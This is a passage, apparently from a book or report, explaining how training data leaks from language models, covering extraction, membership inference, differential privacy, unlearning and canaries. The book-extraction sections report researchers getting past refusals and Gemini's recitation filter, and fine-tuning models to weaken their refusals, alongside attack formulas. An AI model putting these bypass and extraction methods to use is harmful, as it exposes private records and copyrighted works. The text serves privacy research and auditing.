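In ordinary use, a model draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers. Cooper and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*, tested on the 13-billion-weight model from the first version of Llama. The true continuation had a probability of 14.3%, but a slightly altered one had 14.8%, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produced the altered one and the model failed the test. Repeated sampling from the same prompt would have produced the exact text about once in seven attempts.

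Probabilistic extraction measures this chance. Anyone who knows the text and can see the model's probabilities can calculate p, the probability of the whole 50-token continuation, in one pass and without generating anything. An attacker who can only ask for samples misses the text with probability 1 − p each time, and misses it n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting it at least once is therefore

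1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 samples reproduces the memorised text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To raise that chance to 95%, the attacker needs at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1 samples, which rounds up to 299.

| Probability of the exact text | Chance of at least one hit in 100 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Almost 100% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 299 |
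| 0.001 | 9.5% | 2,995 |

Three hundred requests cost little, so a passage that the standard test classifies as safe may be easy to obtain. But the attacker must also recognise the correct text. At p = 0.01, an attacker who asks for Ruth's address 299 times would get about three correct copies and 296 wrong answers. The correct address stands out if the wrong ones all differ, but if the model produces some other plausible address more often, the attacker may well pick that one.

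### Counting near misses

A continuation with one misplaced comma fails an exact-match test. Cooper and colleagues therefore also count a continuation as extracted if it differs from the original by at most five edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The risk for a passage is the total probability of all such continuations.

Nobody can add these up one by one. Replacing at most two of 50 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, already gives more than a trillion variants. Estimating the total by sampling is possible but slow, and for a total of 0.001 it takes around 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers' 2026 method, decoding-constrained beam search, looks only at the most probable continuations:

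1. Starting from the prompt, the search lists the 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 best as partial texts.
2. It extends each partial text by its own 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keeps the 20 most probable.
3. It repeats this until the texts are 50 tokens long, and keeps all 800 candidates from the last step.
4. It discards those more than five edits from the original and adds up the exact probabilities of the rest.

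The sum is a lower bound, because the search can overlook a variant but never includes a wrong one. The search seldom drops a memorised continuation, because such a continuation has to stay near the top of the model's ranking at almost every step. It takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage above, the total was at least 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

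The standard test extracted 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights. Counting exact matches by probability raised the extractable share to 1.42%, and including near misses raised it to 2.57%. The same methods found almost no extractable passages in articles written after the model was trained, so the extra passages are probably not false alarms.

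Many near misses differ from the original only in spacing or punctuation, which doesn't matter to a copyright owner or to Ruth. But five edits can also change her surname and house number. A count of near-verbatim passages therefore has the same weakness as embedding inversion scores, and an auditor concerned with privacy should check separately whether the names and numbers are correct.

### Whole books from commercial systems

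Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model a short passage from a book's opening, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers first had to bypass their safeguards.

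To avoid counting coincidences, they scored only passages of at least 100 nearly identical words that appeared in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
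| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each system, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and it may have memorised more. Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers chose mainly books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised by a Llama model. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

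Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this was about 3,700 words. These results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private email. Copies of famous novels and quotations from them are common online, so a model may have been trained on the same sentences hundreds of times. Ruth's email would appear only in the company's own data, perhaps once.

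Earlier extractions from commercial systems recovered much shorter passages. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues used simple repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to output training data. They counted an output only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched text in a large web collection, and their longest passage was just over 4,000 characters. In a later experiment, Javier Rando and others fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, which weakened its refusals, and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

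### Whether the weights contain a copy

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can be a copy of its training data. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, a decision that was later appealed. England's High Court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself a copy of the photographs used to train it. According to Lemley and Cooper, American courts have yet to decide the question. If a model is a copy, downloading it could infringe copyright even if nobody ever prompts it for the text.

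AI companies have long denied that their models store training text. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that extraction disproves this, because if a model can write out hundreds of words from a novel when those words were not in the prompt, they must be in the weights in some form.

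Lemley and Cooper accept that inference, but don't think it settles the legal question. A file on a disk returns the same text every time, while a model may return a passage on every request, on one request in a thousand, or never. They expect courts to look at how the model behaves and to find a copy of a work only where extracting it is straightforward, an approach they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley formerly represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits they discuss, but had no clients as of July 2026.

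A test based on ease of extraction would presumably treat extracting most of a Harry Potter novel for $2.44, without having to overcome an initial refusal, very differently from extracting a paragraph that appears once in 3,000 samples. The result could also differ for the same weights, because a company can add a filter to its own service, but someone who downloads the model can run it without one.

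### Fine-tuning on an agent's records

Agents give companies a reason to fine-tune and the data to do it with. Their logs of conversations, tool calls and retrieved documents record exactly the work a company wants its model to do better. *TRAP* (2026), a study of memorisation in fine-tuned models, lists support tickets, patient records and hiring files among the data that make such models valuable and that organisations most need to keep private. It also points out that sharing a trained model instead of the data can still leak the data, because the weights contain the memorised values.

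These records can be highly repetitive. If the support agent looks up Ruth's account three times while arranging her replacement pump, the tool returns her address each time. Each reply may also quote all the earlier messages. One complaint could easily put her address into the training data ten times.

In their main experiment, Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on about 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker could only send prompts and knew the text just before each private value. When a value appeared five times, the attacker recovered it in 47% of cases from Gemma-2-2B and 16% from Llama-3.2-1B. At ten copies, the figures rose to 88% and 64%. The attacker recovered almost none of the values from Gemma-3-1B at ten copies, but 62% at 50.

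Values that appeared only once in the training data could almost never be recovered. This is encouraging for a company whose customers each write in once, but the models were much smaller than commercial ones, and larger models memorise more. The researchers also used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and allowed the attacker at most ten samples per value. The training data included no tool traces, so we can still only guess at the effect of the kind of repetition agents produce.

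Fine-tuning doesn't always increase leakage. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* compared leakage from a small Llama model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on examples, and after further training to prefer some answers over others. On one set of synthetic documents, fine-tuning on examples increased the leakage of every kind of personal data. On a small set of pathology reports, it reduced total leakage but increased the leakage of names. The preference training then reduced the leakage of names and addresses from the synthetic documents, and of names from hospital discharge summaries. A company can't assume that a result for one training stage or type of data holds for another.

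A test for word-for-word continuation also doesn't cover every way of asking. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that the degree of verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict whether someone can get the information by asking an ordinary question. For example, a model that can't continue Ruth's email might still answer the question "Where does Ruth Pell live?"

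### Cleaning the data before training

The simplest precaution is to remove names, addresses and account numbers before training. According to the same paper, this reduces leakage but does not necessarily end it. A program that looks for fixed categories can miss a nickname or an unusual diagnosis, and Ruth's insulin pump and operation date might identify her without her name. Having another model rewrite the conversations doesn't make them private either. Traces of the original records can survive in the new text, and in 2025 Atilla Akkus and colleagues found that fine-tuning on model-generated text can increase the extraction of personal data.

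Removing duplicates tackles the main cause of memorisation. In the experiment with 50 fixed values, cutting 20 copies to one would have reduced recovery from 95% to zero. That experiment used identical copies, which software finds easily. But Ruth's address would more often recur in emails that otherwise differ, and a program that compares whole documents would keep all of them. To catch these repeats, the company would have to count how often each address or phone number appears anywhere in the data, then remove or mask the ones that recur.

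### Differentially private training

Private training limits what the model can learn from any one example, without anybody having to decide which details are sensitive. It changes the way the software updates the weights. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each example, which is the list of changes to the weights that would most reduce the penalty on that example, and applies the average over a batch. The private version adds three steps:

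1. **Clip.** If an example's gradient is longer than a limit C, the software shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). One of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
2. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
3. **Track the budget.** Each update reveals a little about the data. The software keeps a running total of this cost, the privacy budget ε, or sets the noise in advance so that the total ends at a chosen value.

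For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the update uses

g̃ = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|) + noise], with noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²)

Clipping means that adding or removing Ruth's email can change the sum by no more than C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. The guarantee resembles the one for noisy vectors, but it compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models,

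Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where M is the training procedure and δ is a small allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. They also ran clipping without noise, to see how much each contributes. The table gives the smallest number of copies at which the attacker recovered at least half the values, and the accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%.

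| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | None up to 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | None up to 50 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | None up to 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | None up to 50 | None up to 50 | None up to 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

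When training used both clipping and noise, the attacker recovered none of the values in 9,600 attempts, and none when taking ten samples for each. Clipping alone had a negligible effect on accuracy but did not reliably prevent leakage. It delayed leakage from Llama, but at 50 copies it raised the recovery rate for Gemma-3 from 62% to 83%.

The formal guarantee doesn't explain this success, because it covers one example and is much weaker for an address that appears in 50. By the usual rule, ε is multiplied by the number of copies, which makes it 250 here and e^ε more than 10¹⁰⁸, a bound so loose that it rules out practically nothing. The zero in 9,600 is an experimental result, and a stronger attack might do better. A company that wants the guarantee to cover Ruth as a person has to group all the examples that mention her and clip them together, so that they count as one.

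The loss of accuracy is serious, and it left VaultGemma's answers no better than guesses. Some of the loss may be avoidable, because Noor and colleagues used the same batch size and learning rate for every type of training to keep the comparison fair. Private training usually does better with much larger batches, which average out more of the noise. *TRAP* proposes a different defence and reports that it reduced the worst leakage with little loss of performance on models with up to 8 billion weights. The tests used student essays, invented job applications and clinical case reports.

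Google trained VaultGemma from scratch with differential privacy. This gives each sequence in Google's training text a formal privacy guarantee, but it doesn't protect text that a company adds later. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma still leaked 46% of the values that appeared 50 times. It leaked later than the other three models, but it also learned the inference task least well, so it may have learned less of everything.

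### Filters on the output

A filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it and leaves the weights unchanged. Google uses one for published works. In the book experiments, Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a notice about reciting existing material. Ahmed and colleagues found they could largely avoid this by changing how they made their requests. Such a filter also needs something to compare the answer with, so a company that wanted to block passages from its customers' emails would have to store those emails, or fingerprints of them, alongside the model.

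A filter can instead detect any text formatted like a phone number or an address. But a support agent has to be able to read Ruth's address back to her, and the text alone doesn't show whether the person asking is Ruth. The filter would also need data on who is logged in and whose address it is.

### Unlearning, and how recall can return

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model by teaching it not to produce that information. This takes less computation than retraining from scratch without the data. However, the model may still hold information it no longer produces, and later training can make it produce that information again.

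Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained six small models on pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails. After further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models recalled fewer of the pairs. One model, GPT-2 Medium, could still give 42 of 100 target addresses. The attackers had this model guess people's addresses, then fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses it was most confident of. Its recall rose to 63, although the attackers had given it no real addresses. Across the six models, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 addresses.

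The researchers then applied the same weight changes to a matching model that had never been trained on the 100 target addresses. That model got 13 right both before and after. Some addresses are easy to guess, since many follow a pattern such as first name and surname. Because the changes helped only the model trained on the addresses, the attack must have done more than improve guessing. It worked much less well when the researchers replaced the addresses with arbitrary strings. Ruth's email address would probably be easier to recover this way than the last digits of her card.

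Deliberate unlearning resisted the attack better than incidental forgetting did. After a mild version of unlearning, the model still gave 71% of the addresses when simply asked, and the attack barely changed that figure. After a stronger version, the model still gave 32%, and the attack recovered no more. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning restored information that unlearning had suppressed.

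Companies also train their chatbots to refuse requests for long passages of copyrighted text. Liu and colleagues tested how well that refusal holds up when a customer fine-tunes the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from other authors' books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced unbroken passages of up to more than 460 words from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less.

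The paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker evidence. It counts every word in any run of five or more words that matches the book, across 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper, who helped write the study of commercial models, objects that five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37. The summaries also gave the models the names, the events and their order, so a capable model could produce matching short phrases without having memorised them. Cooper also estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or about $140 per book, for scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book.

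The paper's breakdown by length supports much of this criticism. In the tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matched text, and runs of 50 words or more under 6%. Liu and colleagues did measure how often outputs written for one book match an unrelated one, and got 11%, well below their average of 49%. But those outputs came from summaries of a different book, so the check doesn't measure how much the summaries themselves revealed. A better control would be a novel published after the models' training, as in the study by Ahmed and colleagues.

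Cooper does not dispute the long passages, or that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised earlier. Llama-3.1-405B shows this most clearly, because Meta released it both before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. On the five-word measure, the original model scored 92% for one book. The chatbot version scored between 10% and 25%, rising to between 50% and 80% after fine-tuning on Murakami. The same objections apply to the exact percentages, but the original model also produced a passage of 2,680 words, far too long to have come from a summary.

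The device company's test of a model is therefore valid only for the version it tested. If the spring model seems to have forgotten Ruth's email by the autumn, further fine-tuning on new conversations could make the email recoverable again, even if those conversations never mention her.

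## Testing whether a record was in the training data

A model can write out a passage from its training data without having memorised it, either by copying words from the prompt or because the passage is so conventional that any capable model would continue it the same way. The standard 50-token test makes such coincidences unlikely but doesn't measure how unlikely they are. Testing whether Ruth's email was in a model's training data requires comparing it with text that was certainly not in that data.

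### Comparing with text the model never saw

In an extreme case from *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded at the same rate on 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages from outside the training data, so repeating a training passage was no evidence that the model had memorised it.

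Less obvious versions of this mistake occur in published research. One method searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text but still makes the model produce it, and counts success as memorisation. With Llama 2 13B, it worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. So the method can't establish that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

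A matched comparison helps separate memorization from ordinary prediction by running the same test on similar text from outside the training data. Cooper and colleagues ran the standard extraction test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. With ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate calculated from the later passages was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only later passage the model completed turned out to have been in its training data.

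If the auditor can see probabilities, the comparison can also produce a threshold for a single record. The auditor scores the record and N control texts by how probable the model finds them, then calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the record) / (N + 1)

Suppose an auditor has 999 customer emails that the device company never used for training, and four of them score at least as high as Ruth's. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the auditor decided beforehand to accept a false-positive rate of 1%, Ruth's email counts as memorised. An email from outside the training data, drawn in the same way as the 999 controls, would pass this test at most 1% of the time. With 99 controls, p could never fall below 0.01, so the auditor would need more controls to test at a lower false-positive rate.

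The 1% limit on false alarms applies to each email separately, so an auditor who tests 10,000 emails that weren't in the training data should expect up to 100 false alarms. Failing the test isn't evidence that an email was absent, because another prompt might get the model to reproduce it.

The controls also have to be as predictable as the record would be if the model had not been trained on it. The Wikipedia comparison does not quite meet this condition because its two sets of passages come from different years. An entry from 2024 may describe events that are absent from the training data, which would make the entry harder for the model to continue and so make the measured false-positive rate too low.

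Cooper and colleagues tested whole books, using a later book by the same author as the control. They removed the control's quotations from older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent Hunger Games novel, and used the probability of the most likely remaining 50-token passage as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four pairs of books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would probably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The rest of the memorised text is evidence of what the model trained on, but nobody could extract it by sampling.

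### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, even if the model would never write it out. The attacker already has the record and usually needs only the probability the model gives each token in the record. Similar attacks exist for documents in an agent's search store, but this section covers only attacks that test the model's weights.

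The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Training reduces this loss, so the attacker guesses that any record with a loss below some threshold was in the training data. However, familiar text can have a low loss without being memorised. A standard out-of-office reply might have a loss of 0.9 in a model that never saw it, while Ruth's email, with its name and address, might still have a loss of 2.1 after training.

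A reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on the record, helps to separate the two. The attacker subtracts the target model's loss on the record from the reference model's loss. If the reference model's loss on the out-of-office reply is also 0.9, the difference is zero. If its loss on Ruth's email is 2.5, the difference is 0.4, which suggests that her email is the one in the training data.

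How large a difference should count depends on the record, because some texts vary more than others from one training run to the next. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, measures this variation. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the record's losses in each group. The score is

Λ = (probability density of the observed loss if the record was in training) / (its density if the record was not)

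Suppose the losses for Ruth's email average 2.0 in models trained with it and 2.4 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. A loss of 2.1 in the tested model is half a standard deviation from the first average and one and a half from the second. This loss is therefore e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2), or about 2.7, times as likely if her email was in the data as if it was not. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), reliable estimates typically take dozens of models trained under matched conditions, which is too expensive for large models.

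Some attacks avoid reference models by looking only at the least likely tokens. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the lowest k% of tokens in the record. With k = 20 and an email of 50 tokens, it uses the ten least likely tokens. The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few tokens with very low probability under the model, while training on the text would have made even an unusual word like "Calder" more likely. A variant, Min-K%++, also adjusts for how predictable each position was for the model. Another attack, Zlib, adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses with ordinary software, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for memorised text.

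Researchers score these attacks in two main ways. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member (a record from the training data) a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The other measure is the true-positive rate, the share of members the attack flags, at a fixed false-positive rate such as 1%. Random guessing would flag 1% of members at that rate. The second measure matters more for claiming that a particular record was in the training data, because an attack can rank records well on average and still be unable to identify any member with confidence.

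### Why early results looked better than they were

To test an attack, researchers need records that were in the training data (members) and comparable records that were not (non-members). For a company's finished model, they often used older texts as members and texts published after training as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, combined Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages from after the start of 2023.

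*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a simple classifier can tell these pages apart without using the language model. By looking only at which words a page contained, it found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later found 52.3%. Such "blind" methods, which never query the model, beat the best reported attacks on all eight test sets in the paper.

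Narrowing the gap in dates didn't fully solve the problem. In one test set, the members were scientific papers from February 2023 and the non-members were from March, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Terms such as "GPT-4" were about 25 times as common in the March papers. Differences in source can have the same effect. If the device company compared support emails used in training with job applications that weren't, the test would mostly measure how the two kinds of document differ.

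Cleaning the data can introduce new differences between members and non-members. To make sure the model hasn't seen the non-members, researchers often discard those that overlap heavily with the training data, but the remaining texts are then unusually distinctive. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models saved partway through training. Because developers shuffle the training data beforehand, the texts a model has already processed (members) and those it would process next (non-members) come from the same mixture. On this test, six known attacks on Pythia, a family of open models, had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51. At a 1% false-positive rate, they identified 0.6% to 2.5% of members.

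In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of the 18 attacks they tested had an average AUC of 0.68, and Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, did as well as any. When they deliberately mismatched the two sets, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the loss attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. A flawed test set can therefore make a useful attack look worthless or a worthless one look useful.

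The type of text affected the attacks' success more than the stage of training did. Eight of the more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on purpose-made maths exercises and 0.59 on everything else. The number of copies didn't explain the gap, and Shi and colleagues didn't find that attacks worked better on mathematical text in general.

### What the strongest attacks achieve

The weak results left open whether the attacks were poor or the models retained too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models per attack. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions but rose to 0.80 for a model that went through its data ten times.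 For many records, the attack's prediction could flip if the same kind of model was trained with a different random seed.

LiRA's most confident guesses were still useful, since 713 of the 1,000 records it ranked highest in one model were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from random guessing. Yet an attacker would have needed roughly 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of those 713. An attacker can therefore learn that a record was in the training data even when extracting its text is impractical. If the training data consisted of letters to a cancer clinic, knowing that it included a person's letter would reveal something about that person.

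The best-controlled evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training, adding one document, chosen by coin toss, from each of 7,814 new pairs matched for type, length and difficulty. The developer's original model had been trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it served as a nearly perfect reference model.

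In each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one document was inserted into the training data once. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. This average effect is clear, but it was seldom enough to identify a particular document. Comparing losses with the reference model found 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised these rates to 16.5% and 31.4%, respectively, but much of the gain came from short, formulaic posts on question-and-answer sites. Attacks without a reference model found at most 1.6% of members, with AUCs of about 0.52 to 0.57. These lower AUCs suggest that the 0.68 in *OLMo-Detect*, which didn't match texts by difficulty, may partly reflect difficulty rather than membership.

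Fine-tuned models leak much more, because they are trained several times on a small set of records and the original model is often available as a reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduces EZ-MIA, an attack that uses only the tokens the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a record tends to raise the probability of the correct token even where another token still ranks first. EZ-MIA measures how the log-probability of each correct token changed with fine-tuning, then divides the sum of the rises by the sum of the falls. If the rises total 1.8 and the falls total 0.3, the score is 6. The attack needs one pass through each model and no training.

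| Model | How it met the text | Attacker's reference | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, up to 2.8 billion weights | Once, in pre-training | None | 0.6–2.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Once, late in pre-training | Same run without the text | 3.8–8.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, one threshold per type of text | Once, late in pre-training | Same run without the text | 16.5–31.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, scientific papers | Eight times | Same run without the text | 79% |
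| Llama-2-7B, news | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Model before fine-tuning | 46.7% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | Full fine-tuning | Model before fine-tuning | 66.3% |

The 79% figure is imprecise because a single record, the highest-scoring of about 100 non-members, set the threshold. The increase with repetition is clearer, from 6% for one copy to 14% for two and 41% for four.

The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. On one set of news articles, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of members when the researchers trained all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when they trained just the weights added by LoRA. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. If the device company fine-tunes a model on its support conversations, using LoRA would probably make it harder to tell whose emails the company used, but the risk to Ruth could still be far higher than in the pre-trained models.

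### When most flagged records are false alarms

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if few of the tested records are members. Suppose an attacker tests a million emails, of which one in 1,000 was in the training data. An attack with a 10% true-positive rate flags 100 of the 1,000 members. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members. Only 100 of the 10,090 flagged emails, about 1%, were in the data. If π is the share of members among the tested records, then

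share of flagged records that are members = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates.

| Members among the tested records | True positives | False positives | Flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66.3% | 1% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.0% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 1% | 90.9% |

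The second and third rows use EZ-MIA's results on GPT-2 at two thresholds. The stricter threshold misses most members, but its flags are twice as likely to be correct, though seven in eight would still be wrong. The last row describes an attacker who already knows that the company trained on half its mailbox. Most of that attacker's flags would be correct, even with a modest attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's share of correct flags also dropped, from nearly perfect to much lower levels, when members were rare and the model wasn't overfitted.

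Testing a collection of documents gives much stronger evidence than testing one, because random variation averages out. With the near-perfect reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the tested model had trained on a set of documents, at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 pairs with a reference trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the publicly released checkpoint from before the insertions.

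A larger collection doesn't correct a poor comparison, though. Training on some scientific papers made OLMo 2 better at predicting others it had never seen, and this effect was larger than the effect of having trained on the paper being tested. One test compared 13 papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, none of which the model had trained on, and wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A group of customers who suspected that the company had trained on their emails could make the same mistake by comparing the emails with any other kind of text.

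*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) takes this objection further, arguing that nobody can know an attack's false-positive rate without a proper sample of texts that could equally well have been in the training data but were not, and that outsiders cannot draw such a sample for a finished commercial model.

### Planting a secret to measure memorisation

A developer can get a proper sample by planting a canary in the training data. A canary is a unique made-up string, such as "The access code is" followed by a random six-digit number. The other 999,999 possible numbers are ideal controls because the planted one was chosen at random.

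Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure for this purpose. After training, the developer ranks every candidate by the probability the model gives it and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the planted number ranks first among a million, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs if they try the most likely numbers first. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that a canary the model hasn't memorised ranks about halfway down the list on average, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

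In an early test, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small model's training data. The trained model gave it about 15 times the probability of the next most likely version, which differed by one digit. They also used the method to test Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails.

The model may not write out a planted number with high exposure, because the number can outrank every other number and still be less likely than some ordinary word. Exposure can reveal memorisation that is too weak for an extraction test to find, but it is a poor guide to how many requests an attacker would need.

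The result also depends on how the developer builds the canary. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails and planted a four-digit code in the signature of some of the finished versions. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.29 bits. When the rough email also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions. A few copies could be enough for the models to recall the code later if the rough email left it out, because they then had to learn the code itself.

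This distinction applies to a support agent. If Ruth's message gives her address and the agent's reply repeats it, training on the reply mostly rewards copying the address from the message. If the company drops her message from the training example but keeps the reply, the model can lower its loss on the address only by memorising it. A canary that tests one case would give the company a misleading estimate for the other.

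Other canaries in the same training run can also change the result. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, canaries that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure when others appeared up to 64 times, but no more than the baseline when every canary appeared twice. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which canaries weaken one another's signals. Developers can't easily avoid these effects, because the standard alternative to planting many canaries at once takes well over 100 training runs.

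When a code appeared in training strongly affected the results in OpenAI's experiments. A code that appeared a few times near the end could have a higher exposure than one that appeared many times early on. In the OLMo 2 experiment, by contrast, early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end of training. The early documents had affected the model more, because the weight changes shrank over the run, but later training had erased most of that effect. A company would therefore have to spread its canaries through the data in the same way as its real records. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low risk under one set of choices is not enough evidence of a low risk under another.

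### Memorised behaviour without matching text

These tests all look for particular words, but a model can also reproduce what a piece of training data does without repeating its wording. This matters most for code, where a company may care more about its pricing rules than about its variable names.

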